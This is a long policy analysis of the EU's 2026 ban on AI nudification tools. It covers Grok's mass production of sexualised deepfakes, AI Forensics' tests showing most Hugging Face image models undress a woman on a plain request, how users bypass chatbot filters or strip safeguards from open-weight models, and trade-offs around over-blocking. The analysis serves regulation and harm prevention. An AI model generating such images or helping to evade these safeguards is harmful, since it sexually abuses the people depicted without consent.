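The ten sites received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October 2026 and more than 38 million worldwide, according to figures that Mantzarlis and Shultz took from Similarweb, a web analytics company. That is about 200,000 visits a day from the EU. The EU accounts for about one in six visits but only about one in eighteen of the world's people, so its residents use these sites more heavily than the world average.

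The number of visits doesn't measure the number of victims, because one user may come back many times and some visitors leave without uploading anything. The figures also predate the ban, so they can't show whether it has had any effect. They will be more useful as a baseline if somebody repeats the count in a few months.

Demand had apparently been growing. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reported more than 10 million visits to ten leading sites in October 2025. The figure a year later was nearly four times as high, but the comparison is rough because the two lists may contain different sites.

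The ten sites are also only part of the market. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the online-harms research organisation ISD, identified 181 websites that let users nudify uploaded pictures of real people. Together they had over 40 million unique visitors a month, and the most popular had 9 million. These totals aren't directly comparable with those in the December audit, which counted visits rather than visitors. But if one site closes, its users will have many others to try.

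### The companies that keep the sites running

All ten sites use Cloudflare, an American company that speeds up websites and protects them from attacks. Eight let users log in with a Google account, and at least five accept payment through Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Apple Pay or Revolut. These counts come from Grüne's summary of the analysis. At least two sites send photos to what they label as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers also found adverts on Meta for the platform behind one site.

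An earlier, larger review, Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, found much the same dependence. Of the 85 sites it covered, 62 (73%) appeared to use Amazon or Cloudflare for hosting or content delivery, and Google's sign-on worked on 53 (62%).

The ban does not directly require these companies to stop, because delivering a site's pages or processing its card payments does not make them providers or deployers. But Van Sparrentak argues that whoever earns money from online violence is complicit in it, and Schilling wants Google, Visa and Mastercard held responsible. In October, Shultz and colleagues had already proposed due-diligence duties for app stores, payment providers, hosts and domain registrars. They also suggested British-style "failure to prevent" liability, under which a company is liable for abuse it did too little to stop.

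Such duties would make sense because the suppliers are few and easy to find, unlike the operators. Some duties would hurt the sites more than others. A site that loses Google's login can ask for an email address instead, as most of those in the Dutch test did. Losing search listings would hurt more, but ISD found that only 25% of the traffic to the ten biggest sites came from unpaid search results, while 52.4% came from direct visits.

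Payments look like the better target because nine of the ten sites that Offlimits examined sold credits or subscriptions, and an operator who can't take cards loses income wherever the business is based. But card companies facing liability might also drop lawful adult businesses that are hard to tell apart from nudifiers. A duty limited to sites that a regulator or court has already found illegal would reduce that risk, but it would make card companies wait for the authorities to act first.

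## Grok and the question of what counts as adequate safeguards

The ten websites in the first-day test exist to undress people, so filters would not make them legal. A general product such as a chatbot is a harder case, because someone can use it both to write a cover letter and to make a nude of a colleague. Whether it is legal depends on its safeguards. Grok, xAI's chatbot, which is built into Elon Musk's social network X, made this problem famous.

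### What users did with Grok

Grok gained a picture-editing function on X in late December 2025. An "avalanche" of sexualised deepfakes of women and girls followed, made and shared directly on the network, according to *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, by Seck and Maier (2026) of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights organisation. A user needed only a photo and a few words to make a deepfake. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) writes that people used Grok to undress children and put them in sexualised positions, and that some of the images showed children being physically hurt.

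The lower of the two main estimates of the scale is at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or about 200,000 a day. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* attributes it to the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit watchdog. The higher estimate, which LexisNexis (2026) attributes to the Center alone, is three million sexualised images of women and children in a matter of days.

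Images of children account for very little of the gap between the two estimates, because Vergnolle cites a figure of 23,000 for them, under 1% of the higher total. The rest presumably comes from differences in the period covered and in what counted as sexualised. Since both numbers are estimates, it is safer to say that Grok produced millions of such images than to rely on either figure.

Neither total shows how many images would be illegal to produce under the new ban. Seck and Maier point out that many of the pictures showed women in bikinis, which the ban does not necessarily cover. Vergnolle describes the 23,000 images of children as child sexual abuse material, while the European Commission has spoken of content that "may amount to" it. The EU's definition covers sexually explicit conduct and depictions of a child's sexual organs for primarily sexual purposes, so some sexualised pictures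 of children may fall outside it.

### X's restrictions and the Commission's investigation

X first restricted the tool to paying subscribers. It changed course under pressure from European regulators and announced further measures in January, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*. However, BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026) cites a Politico report that these measures did not apply to people using Grok's built-in assistant.

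Charging for the tool was a poor remedy. It reduced the number of people who could make the images and perhaps deterred some who did not want to give payment details, but subscribers could still use it to digitally undress people. It also gave people who wanted such images a reason to subscribe.

On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of deploying Grok's functions in the EU (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It also widened an investigation begun in December 2023 to look further at how X's recommender systems choose what users see. An official told reporters that X's countermeasures had not convinced the Commission. LexisNexis quotes Virkkunen's warning against treating European women's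 and children's rights as "collateral damage".

The case rests mainly on Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act, which require very large platforms to assess systemic risks and take measures against them. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* reports that the Commission prepared the investigation with Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, and that the British regulator Ofcom had opened its own inquiry earlier that month.

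More than ten months later, the Commission's case was still open. Vergnolle, writing on 3 December 2026, discusses its outcome as still to come. This is slow for the people in the pictures but not unusual for such a case. The Commission took two years to reach its first decision in the proceedings it opened in December 2023. It fined X €120 million for deceptive design, poor advertising transparency and insufficient data access for researchers, none of which concerned Grok.

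Vergnolle's research suggests that the Commission has a good case. X had published three annual risk reports, and none of them mentioned Grok. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok, which comes in three variants, and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system. In both cases X should have assessed it, though X might reply that Grok is a separate product. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item".

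### Whether the EU needed a new rule for this

The new ban may look unnecessary if the Digital Services Act already covered Grok. Vergnolle doubts that adding provisions is better than vigorously enforcing existing ones. That doubt is reasonable here because X already had to assess the risks of a major new function before releasing it, and Seck and Maier consider it "more than likely" that X did not do so in good faith.

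But the Digital Services Act applies to online platforms, so it helps against a fake nude only once somebody shares the picture on one. It does not cover a picture that a user makes in a private chat with an assistant and sends to a school friend, or the many image generators that are not part of a platform. The AI Act's earlier rules didn't fill this gap. Seck and Maier explain that the voluntary code for the most powerful general-purpose models lists intimate fakes as a risk to consider, but lets providers decide whether to assess and reduce it.

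A ban on purpose-built nudifiers alone would not have filled the gap either. Such a ban depends on the system's intended purpose, and xAI offers Grok as a general assistant that answers questions and makes pictures. A regulator would have had to prove that xAI meant Grok to undress people without their consent. Vergnolle accuses xAI of deliberately pursuing edgier content, but that is not the same as intending to produce non-consensual nudes. xAI could have argued that its users were misusing a lawful product, and it would probably have won.

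The safeguards test avoids this argument because it doesn't depend on the provider's intention. Köver explains that for general generators and chatbots, the ban applies to the part of the system that makes the prohibited content, so a breach doesn't necessarily make the whole chatbot illegal. xAI could therefore comply by fixing or switching off picture editing, while keeping Grok available for other uses such as summarising emails.

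### The safeguards test applied to Grok

The ban did not apply during the Grok scandal in January 2026, so it covers only how Grok has worked since 2 December. The January version is still the most useful example because so much is known about it.

#### "A reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome"

An outcome can be foreseeable even if the provider never wanted it. By late 2025 nudification websites had millions of visitors, and researchers had warned for years about how people used them. A company that let anyone edit any photo on a social network could have predicted that some users would ask for nudes. Even if xAI did not foresee this at launch, it must have known a few days later, when the pictures were widespread on its sister platform.

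The word "reproducible" excludes flukes, but Grok's users got sexualised pictures hundreds of thousands of times a day, too often for them to be flukes. A regulator would still have to show that Grok reproducibly generated pictures that exposed intimate parts or depicted sexual activity, and the totals don't separate those from pictures of people in bikinis.

#### "Without requiring significant technical modification"

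Retraining a model or removing its safety components would presumably count as a significant change, while typing a request would not. Grok's users only typed ordinary text prompts into the product as xAI had released it, so a regulator would have had no difficulty with this condition.

Harder cases involve people who download a model and change it themselves, which xAI's users did not need to do.

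#### "Reasonable and adequate" safeguards

Under recital 12 of the European Union's amending regulation, what is "reasonable" depends on the specific system, so a student who publishes a small tool need not do as much as a company with tens of millions of users. "Adequate" measures must reflect the state of the art and be shown to work, so installing the same filter as everyone else is not enough if it lets too much through.

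xAI would have struggled on both counts. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025, against an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of the year. Staff numbers don't prove that a filter is bad, since a small team can install a good one. But they make it hard to believe that anybody was testing the product thoroughly or reading complaints. Plaintiffs in the United States also claim that xAI failed to use "industry-standard guardrails". A court has yet to decide that, but it is close to the question that an EU regulator would ask about the state of the art.

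xAI's paywall would probably not have counted as an adequate safeguard. Recital 12 lists "usage restrictions" among possible safeguards, and a paywall is a kind of usage restriction. But under the recital, adequacy depends on the likelihood of prohibited material, and a paywall doesn't make a paying customer's request any less likely to succeed.

#### Correcting "observed or reported misuse"

A provider must also respond when its safeguards fail. The recital sets a higher standard for companies that keep control of their system through a platform or website, and suggests that they monitor misuse and give people a way to report it. xAI has that control because it runs Grok on its own servers and can change it for everyone at once, unlike a developer whose model people have already downloaded.

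The article sets no deadline for a correction. At the rate implied by the lower estimate, each day of delay meant about 200,000 more sexualised images, so a correction ought to take hours or days for a product of this size. X acted within weeks, but it began with a paywall, and if Politico's report is right, its later fix did not cover one of the ways to reach the same tool. A regulator could fairly call that incomplete, because the misuse could continue by that route.

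Based on public information, Grok would very likely have failed the test in early January, if there were enough explicit pictures to count as reproducible. We would need new tests of the current product to know whether it would fail today.

### Who would bring the case, and with what evidence

The Commission supervises AI systems that are part of a very large platform, so the Commission, rather than a national regulator, would apply the ban to Grok on X. According to Recital 32, this should keep enforcement of the AI Act and the Digital Services Act consistent.

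For such systems, the recital makes the platform's own risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act the "first point of entry". This early check is useless if a company leaves a product out of its reports. X's three reports contained nothing about Grok, so officials who started there would have found nothing to assess. The AI Office can still investigate breaches afterwards.

Officials also need a company's consent to use information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other. The Commission has been investigating Grok since January and may have learned much about its filters. If it opened a case under the AI Act, it would need X's consent to use that information, and X would have little reason to give it. The rule protects companies from investigators who collect information for one purpose and use it for another, but here the Commission may have to ask X for the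 same documents twice.

Authorities must not punish the same conduct twice under the Digital Services Act and the AI Act, and they have to take earlier fines into account. A Digital Services Act decision against X would therefore not prevent a later AI Act case about Grok's behaviour after 2 December, but it could reduce the fine if the conduct overlapped.

### A test without a pass mark

Seck and Maier accept that no technical safeguard can stop every prohibited image, and they welcomed lawmakers' decision not to demand perfection. Commenting on the drafts in March 2026, they objected that nobody had explained which measures would be sufficient. Two providers could interpret "effective" very differently and each honestly believe that it complied.

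The final regulation is more specific than those drafts. Its recital 12 lists measures such as refusal training, content classification and abuse detection, which are sometimes mistaken for Commission guidance. The Commission's own guidelines are still a draft, according to Techkoll's short Swedish report *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Providers therefore had to comply from 2 December without final guidance.

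A company can also use every technique on the list and still have a filter that fails too often, and neither the article nor the recital specifies what failure rate is acceptable.

If users sent 100,000 prohibited requests to each of two image generators, a filter that fails 3% of the time would let through 3,000 illegal images, and one that fails 13% of the time would let through 13,000. The first filter would fail to protect 3,000 women, even though most people would call it good and perhaps call the second mediocre.

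A product's size matters as much as the percentage of prohibited requests its filter misses. At the height of the scandal, Grok made about 200,000 sexualised images a day. If users had sent that many prohibited requests and a filter had missed only 3% of them, Grok would still have produced 6,000 images a day. McGill's figure for other nudification tools, fewer than one hundred images an hour, comes to less than 2,400 a day. So a huge platform with a good filter could do more harm than a dedicated undressing site with none. In practice, demand would fall once most requests failed, because people who were only curious would give up. Still, a single percentage for every provider would be stricter than necessary for a tool with a few hundred users and too lenient for one with 80 million.

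Köver reports that OpenAI and Google block prompts that ask for a person naked or in a sexual act, but that users can get around these blocks. Since the definition compares safeguards with the state of the art, a provider can argue that a filter users can bypass meets that standard. The second half of the definition should prevent this by requiring that measures also demonstrably work, but the phrase "sufficiently reduce" leaves plenty of room for argument.

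Seck and Maier proposed that providers explain in detail how their safeguards work and how effective they expect them to be, so that independent technologists could test those claims. This is more practical than setting a number. Article 5 doesn't require such explanations, but the requirement would have been a sensible addition because outsiders can check a published claim. A company that promised a 3% failure rate but had a 13% rate would find it hard to call its safeguards adequate. The guidelines could still encourage publication, though they can't make it compulsory.

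### Who is responsible when somebody gets past a filter

Lejla Eva Podgoršek and Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) of AlgorithmWatch support the ban in their April position paper, *Addition to the AI Act*, but argue that it is virtually impossible to guarantee that nobody will circumvent a safeguard. They would therefore hold providers liable only for failing to implement adequate protections. They think a system that people can bypass only with "considerable effort" should stay legal. AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* adds that third parties who deliberately remove safeguards must be liable themselves.

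This is fair as a matter of responsibility. If a provider were liable for every image a determined user managed to produce, its only safe course would be to stop offering image generation. It would also be odd to treat a company that spends heavily on prevention the same as one that spends nothing.

The final text follows much of this reasoning but is stricter on providers. AlgorithmWatch wanted to protect providers with appropriate safeguards from liability for misuse and jailbreaks. Under recital 12, safeguards must account for circumvention that is reasonably foreseeable and needs no significant technical modification, so providers have to anticipate common jailbreaks.

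I think the stricter version is right about that, because effort alone is a poor measure. A workaround may take one person weeks to find and everybody else a few seconds to copy. If only the first person's effort mattered, the provider could leave a widely known workaround unfixed indefinitely. The duty to correct reported misuse prevents this. The provider may have an excuse when somebody first discovers the workaround, but not a month after people have reported it.

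AlgorithmWatch's paper calls for protections both in the underlying model and at the point where users enter their requests, with regular reviews and a way for users to report weaknesses. Its argument offers little help to xAI, which can't blame users for getting around safeguards when there were so few. Vergnolle writes that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built".

### Over-blocking and proof of consent

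Stricter filters also refuse more harmless requests. Seck and Maier warn that providers must draw a fine distinction between prohibited pictures and those the ban doesn't cover, and that lawmakers should be realistic about what lawful users will lose. If a photo-editing app wrongly refuses 1% of a million innocent requests, that is 10,000 refusals, which might include a swimwear shop's catalogue, a leaflet on breast cancer and a painter's study of an invented model. A company can usually let fewer prohibited pictures through by blocking anything remotely similar, and the ban sets no penalty for refusing too much.

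Consent is a harder problem, because no filter can detect it. AlgorithmWatch would require apps and general-purpose AI to obtain consent whenever they create content that shows real people, with exceptions for artistic freedom and satire. Read literally, this goes far beyond nudity: someone would need the agreement of everyone in a group photo before brightening the sky behind them. It would also burden the small open-source developers whom the same paper wants to protect, since they often have no way to contact anyone. A consent duty limited to intimate edits would be much easier to defend.

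The adopted rules are closer to that narrower duty. Only providers of systems intended for intimate images are expected to distribute those systems in a way that allows reliable proof of consent. The provider of a general image generator can avoid the need to prove consent by blocking intimate edits of real people.

For services that want to serve consenting adults, Seck and Maier worry about privacy, particularly for sex workers. A performer who wants to edit her own nude photos might have to submit an identity document and a live picture of her face to prove that she is the person shown. The company would then hold her legal name alongside her intimate images, and a leak could expose her to her family, her landlord or a stalker. The check is meant to protect women from sexual abuse, but it could put her at greater risk of it. Recital 12 requires such systems to comply with EU data protection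 law, which should limit what a company collects and how long it keeps it. A service could, for instance, confirm the match and then delete the document. But customers would have to trust the service to delete it, and nudification companies have given them little reason to.

The final ban on intimate material also lacks the exception for satire that AlgorithmWatch wanted. It covers a lifelike fake nude of a politician even if the maker calls it satire, but not a cartoon of the same politician naked, because a cartoon is not realistic. That distinction seems right, since a satirist can make the point with a drawing, which viewers can't mistake for a photograph.

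Unlike the EU ban, a Minnesota nudification law that xAI has challenged has no consent condition, so an adult's agreement to an intimate edit of their own photo does not make the edit lawful for the provider. The EU's definition covers such an edit only if the person has not agreed, which makes a complaint of overreach stronger against Minnesota's law. The difference may be small for users of mainstream chatbots, because a provider that cannot check consent will probably refuse the edit in both places.

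## Hugging Face and image models that anyone can download

A developer who publishes a model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its output, gives up the control that xAI has kept over Grok. Anyone can then download this "open-weight" model, alter it, run it at home or build a website around it. At least two of the ten sites in the first-day test seem to have been built around such models.

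Many developers share their models on Hugging Face, which hosted over 2.9 million AI models of all kinds in July 2026. The site also hosts 1.5 million "Spaces", free demonstrations that let people try a model in their browser. The European nonprofit AI Forensics investigated these Spaces in summer 2026. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, cites the results as evidence that a ban on apps will fail to address the problem, because the tools "do not need to be apps at all".

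### What AI Forensics tested

In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) describe three tests, each with its own sample. For the first, they took the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face's default ranking listed as most relevant on 25 June 2026 and identified the models behind them. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and a six-word instruction to keep her pose and face but make her topless. Seven of the top nine models did so. They tried only this wording and did not try to get past any filters.

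The ban's list of intimate parts includes exposed female breasts, so the same edit of a real woman's photo without her consent would be prohibited material. Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, calls the nine tools the most used on the site, but a ranking by relevance doesn't necessarily reflect use.

The 3% moderation figure comes from a larger sample. The researchers collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 generative tasks, up to 100 for each, and had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video. These numbered nearly 500, according to a letter from Senator Margaret Hassan to Hugging Face, published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). In 3% of them, or about 15, the Space's author had added a check on the finished picture. None checked the user's request or the uploaded photo.

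The 3% is therefore a share of popular image and video Spaces, not of all the models on Hugging Face. Stan's statement that only 3% had "any moderation at all" is slightly too strong, because a Space's code doesn't show whether the developer trained the underlying model to refuse.

To measure demand, the researchers published image-editing Spaces that logged each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages, and 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture, and 95% of those people were women. About 53 of the sexual requests (6.7%) targeted a minor, and some of these may also be counted in the 83%. Only 3.6% of all requests concerned recognisable people, so most of the targets were not celebrities.

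Bouchaud and Semenzin treat the 73% as a lower bound because they had not advertised their Spaces as sexual, but this is uncertain. Since every request failed, someone who wanted a nude may have reworded the request several times, and to protect privacy the researchers logged nothing that would distinguish one user from another. People whom ChatGPT or Gemini has refused also have a reason to try Hugging Face. The test shows that many such requests reach ordinary-looking image editors there, but the researchers could not tell how many people made them or how many of the uploaded pictures showed real people.

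### Hugging Face's response

Hugging Face's rules prohibit sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. According to Hassan's letter, which relies on WIRED's reporting, the company acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of image-editing tools use safeguards and said it was working on it. It also said that filtering requests or scanning results across the whole platform would not be technically possible. Hassan asked what the limitations were and whether the company had ever tried. Loupia reports that France's High Commissioner for Childhood, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the French police service for reporting illegal online content.

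In August, AI Forensics disputed the claim that this was impossible. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026) proposes testing the Spaces themselves. A program sends each Space a picture and asks it to undress the person, then checks whether the result is sexual and whether the face still matches the original. Of the 55 "trending" image-editing Spaces, 83% used the same open-source framework, which usually allows this kind of automated access. Bouchaud and Faddoul built such a system, and it found several Spaces that could undress people.

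Both sides may be right, since they are discussing different measures. Hugging Face is talking about monitoring all the traffic through programs that other people wrote, while Bouchaud and Faddoul would test samples of those programs from outside, without monitoring every use. Their method needs an arbitrary threshold for how similar two faces must be, can miss degrading edits that leave the person dressed, and does not detect tools that produce a celebrity's face without an uploaded photo. Still, it would probably have caught much of what the first test found, and Hugging Face, which hosts 1.5 million Spaces, can afford to run it on the popular ones.

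Developers who want a filter can also download one for free. Hugging Face's *Model Card for NCII-Light-Guard v0.1* describes a small model that scores how likely an editing request is to produce non-consensual intimate imagery. The model works mainly in English and processes only the text of the request, so it can't take into account who is in the photo. Its makers offer it as a minimal step that adds almost no computing time to a Space. The card showed 28 downloads in the previous month, so offering a free filter will not be enough to close the gap.

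### Why downloadable models are hard for this law

The ban covers AI systems, but developers often upload only a model. Under recital 97 of the original AI Act, a model becomes a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. On that reading, a Hugging Face Space that undresses people is a system, but the file of parameters behind it may not be. Recital 12's mention of open-source releases slightly favors the opposite reading. The Commission's final guidelines would be a good place to settle this.

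A ban is also hard to enforce against models that people can copy. A regulator can order a website to stop offering nudification, but deleting a model from one site leaves every downloaded copy intact. In 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 models, each able to recreate a real person's likeness, to Hugging Face after Civitai, another model-sharing site, banned them under pressure from payment processors. Hugging Face then removed some of these tools, but Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that many others remained in 2026 and that most of the uploaders it had identified earlier still seemed to have accounts.

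People can also alter the models they download. A common technique, LoRA, trains a small add-on file that changes what a large model produces, for example so that it can generate one woman's face. *Deepfakes on Demand*, a study of thousands of image models on Hugging Face and Civitai, found that training such an add-on takes little time or computing power and that 96% of the deepfake models targeted women. These add-ons don't fit the law's categories well. An add-on does nothing until somebody combines it with a base model, so its maker has arguably not offered a system, and the base model's developer doesn't know about the woman it depicts.

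Finally, a man who runs the altered model on his own computer sends no request to any company, so no company can refuse him, notice a pattern of abuse or suspend his account. Many of the safeguards suggested in recital 12 work best when a provider still operates the system. If the man is acting privately, the ban probably applies to nobody at this stage, though criminal law may apply to him.

### Who is responsible at each stage

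Article 2(12) of the AI Act exempts systems released under free and open-source licences from most of the Act's rules, but not systems that fall under Article 5. A free, open-source nudifier is therefore as illegal as a paid one if somebody has placed it on the EU market or put it into service.

Under Article 3, making a system available on the market means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", even if it is free. A company that gives away a model to attract customers probably meets this definition. It is less clear whether a hobbyist does, such as a student who uploads a weekend project.

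The original developer is responsible if the release counts as a system and fails the safeguards test. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online reprint, corrections after release need only be reasonable given how the developer released the system. A developer can publish a safer version and ask hosting sites to withdraw the old one, but can't be expected to repair copies on strangers' computers. Because later correction is limited, protections built in before release should count for more.

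Hugging Face, as the hosting site, is the least exposed legally, because it does not become a provider or deployer merely by storing files that others publish under their own names. Spaces are a harder case, because Hugging Face's machines run many of them and so process the photos. A lead AI Forensics researcher, quoted in Hassan's letter, said that lacking "the means or will to moderate" should not exempt the company from responsibility. This is convincing as a moral argument, and the company's means should be growing, since Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the chipmaker Nvidia has bought it. Legally, though, a Space's author still looks more like the provider than Hugging Face does.

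The ban may affect hosts indirectly. The Digital Services Act requires them to act on notices of illegal content, which can include offers of illegal products and services. If a Space breaches Article 5, anyone could probably report it as illegal content, and Hugging Face would risk liability if it ignored the notice. This gives campaigners a new way to act against Spaces, but somebody has to find and report each one, a burden critics wanted to take off victims.

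**Someone who alters the model** becomes a provider if they build a new system and offer it to others under their own name. If they only post the altered parameters, they may escape the ban for the same reasons as the original developer. If they keep the parameters to themselves, they aren't a provider because they haven't offered anything to others.

**The operator of a public tool** has the clearest responsibility. Someone who publishes a Space or website for undressing people breaches the ban wherever the model came from. If the tool is a general image editor, the safeguards test applies. An editor that makes a woman topless on a plain request, with no check before or after generating the image, would very likely fail it. But the operator might be an anonymous account. TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Deepfake Tests Raise New Risks for AI Procurement* (2026) also points out that the platform,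 the model's publisher, the application's developer and the company running the model may all be different parties. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann of AlgorithmWatch wanted applications to disclose which models they use. A regulator would then at least know which developer to ask about the safeguards.

### The dispute over open-source liability

Shultz and colleagues want the EU to enforce the ban fully and to extend the rules to the misuse of open-weight models. Their complaint that current law acts too late is stronger for open-weight models than for websites, because nobody can withdraw a model once people have copied it.

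AlgorithmWatch, however, warns against making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse by others, Köver reports. It argues that such liability would paralyse free research and leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it. This is plausible. A large company can keep its model on its own servers, filter every request and pay lawyers, but a university group that publishes its model's parameters so that others can check its work cannot monitor how people use them. The group's safest response to unlimited liability would be to publish nothing.

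Köver writes that the new rules take account of this, because anyone who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, is liable for the result as a new system. Recitals 10 to 16, which explain the ban, do not state this liability rule explicitly, but it is a reasonable inference from the definition of a provider and from the safeguards test, which excludes outcomes that require "significant technical modification".

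The rule only partly achieves what Shultz and colleagues want. It works against a business that strips the safeguards from a model and sells access to the result, but it does not help when the person who altered the model is anonymous or never offers it to anyone. It is also irrelevant when no alteration was needed, as with the seven models that undressed the woman on a plain request. In those cases, the question is whether the developer and the operator did enough to prevent this.

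The rule is more reassuring for open-source developers, but how much it protects them depends on the word "significant". Most of the few Spaces that checked their pictures used SafetyChecker, a ready-made add-on that flags explicit images after the model has made them. Anyone who copies the code can leave the add-on out. If that counted as a significant modification, a developer could attach a weak filter, let others delete it and blame them for the result. The better reading is that removing a detachable filter is foreseeable and trivial, so a developer should also build protection into the model, for example by cleaning the training data. Someone who then retrains the model to produce nudes has made a significant change and should be responsible for it. LoRA makes this distinction harder to draw because it lets people retrain a model with little effort.

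A stricter duty would not have to apply to every small laboratory. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found that sexual AI videos come disproportionately from a few models, including Wan 2.x, whose variants spread largely through a few sites such as Civitai. Alibaba, which makes Wan, can afford far more testing than a doctoral student can, and the safeguards test lets regulators take that difference into account. If regulators started with the few models that cause most of the harm, they could meet much of Shultz and colleagues' demand with little burden on open research.

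## The Commission's questions to Apple, Google and Meta

On 2 December 2026, the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps. Companies that run app stores, search engines and social networks have a large influence on how many people use these apps, because anyone can tap an advert or install an app, while running an open-weight model at home takes some skill.

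### What the Commission asked and what may follow

The European Commission's questions covered Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta's services. The Commission considers app stores "often the main way users access these apps", with search engines as another route. It asked whether the companies had properly assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence, and what they do to stop people, including minors, from downloading illegal apps.

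Benton writes that the Commission "demanded" this information, but that word may be a little strong. Under Article 67 of the Digital Services Act, the Commission can send a simple request or order a reply by formal decision. A company can be fined for giving an incorrect or misleading answer to a simple request, but not for ignoring it. The Commission announced "requests for information", so it probably sent simple requests. It had to set a deadline for replies but did not publish it. Apple, Google and Meta do not appear to have answered publicly so far, and companies' written replies are normally confidential.

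A request can lead to an investigation and fines but does not imply that a company has broken the law, according to the news agency AFP, as cited in Kommersant's *Apple и Google обязали представить отчеты о борьбе с дипфейк-порно в ЕС* (2026). Reporting on a similar request in 2025, the German broadcaster DW said the Commission may open formal proceedings if it suspects an infringement and can impose a fine of up to 6% of annual turnover if it establishes one.

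The Commission can take a long time to move from asking questions to opening proceedings. In September 2025 it asked Booking.com, both app stores and Google Search how they dealt with financial scams, according to *Commission requests information under Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2025). It opened proceedings against Booking.com almost thirteen months later, according to its list of supervised services, though these may concern something other than scams. The Grok investigation began about a month after the scandal did, so the Commission can move faster when the harm is obvious and public.

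The European Commission had already asked Apple and Google how they protect minors, as it announced in *Commission scrutinises safeguards for minors on Snapchat, YouTube, Apple App Store* (2025). The questions included how the stores manage the risk from apps such as gambling apps and "tools to create non-consensual sexualised content", according to SCL's *European Commission scrutinises child protection protocols under Digital Services Act*.

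The Commission looks slow in asking about the same tools again after fourteen months, but the law has changed in that time. In October 2025 no EU law expressly prohibited nudifiers, so a store could treat one mainly as a breach of its own rules. Purpose-built nudifiers are now illegal products throughout the EU, and stores will find it harder to explain why they still offer them.

### Why the ban does not cover these companies

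The ban applies only to providers and deployers, the same two groups listed in the summary of the May deal in the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect with fines*, writes that the ban "bites at every level of the chain", but this is true only if the chain consists of those two groups. A company that merely lists or advertises somebody else's nudifier belongs to neither. An app store might count as a "distributor", the AI Act's term for a company that makes another company's system available, but Article 5(1a) contains no rule for distributors.

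The Digital Services Act fills part of this gap. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which include Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search, Facebook and Instagram. Shultz and colleagues point out that the duty to assess systemic risks, which is at issue in the Grok case, expressly covers gender-based violence. In that assessment, platforms must also take account of how they select and show adverts, so Meta can't treat a nudifier's advert as the advertiser's problem alone.

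Smaller platforms and web hosts mainly have to act on notices of illegal content. Domain registrars, which sell web addresses, and companies that deliver a site's pages, such as Cloudflare, have even lighter duties, such as naming a contact point and responding to orders from authorities. The duties of advertising networks that place banners on other people's websites are less clear, because they may be neither platforms nor hosts.

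Payment companies fall outside the Digital Services Act. Financial law requires them to verify their customers' identities and to report money they suspect comes from crime, but no EU law clearly obliges them to refuse nudifiers as customers. The Commission could therefore question Apple about an app in its store, but it had no comparable power to ask Visa about a website that takes cards.

The Commission's choice of companies reflects its powers more than how people reach nudifiers. People can use the ten websites in the first-day test without an app store, so Google's search results matter more for those sites than anything either app store does.

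### The adverts in Ireland

The Journal, an Irish news site, found in January 2025 that Meta had shown Irish users almost 10,000 sponsored posts for a single undressing service since December. They appeared on Facebook, Instagram and Messenger. One version advertised an app that "can see through objects" and showed a woman dancing in her clothes, then the same woman apparently undressed.

Reporters searched Meta's public advert library for four links to the service and got about 9,500 results. Even if the count ran until the end of January, that averages more than 150 new adverts a day. The reporters' count does not measure how many people saw the adverts. Meta removed some within an hour, while others stayed up for as long as four days.

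Meta's policies already prohibited the adverts, and Meta had deleted all of them by the time The Journal published its count, but the advertisers posted new versions from different profiles. Removing adverts one at a time was unlikely to work when they could be replaced so easily. The Journal found thousands of adverts through four links, so Meta could presumably have stopped most of the campaign by blocking those links, at least until the operator registered new addresses.

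Meta had little legal reason to do more. Legal experts told The Journal that Irish law prohibited sharing or threatening to share a fake nude of someone, but not making one. An advert for a tool that made such pictures was therefore not clearly illegal under the Digital Services Act, which relies on other laws to define illegal content. The same advert is much easier to report as illegal under the new ban, because it promotes a product that nobody may offer in the EU.

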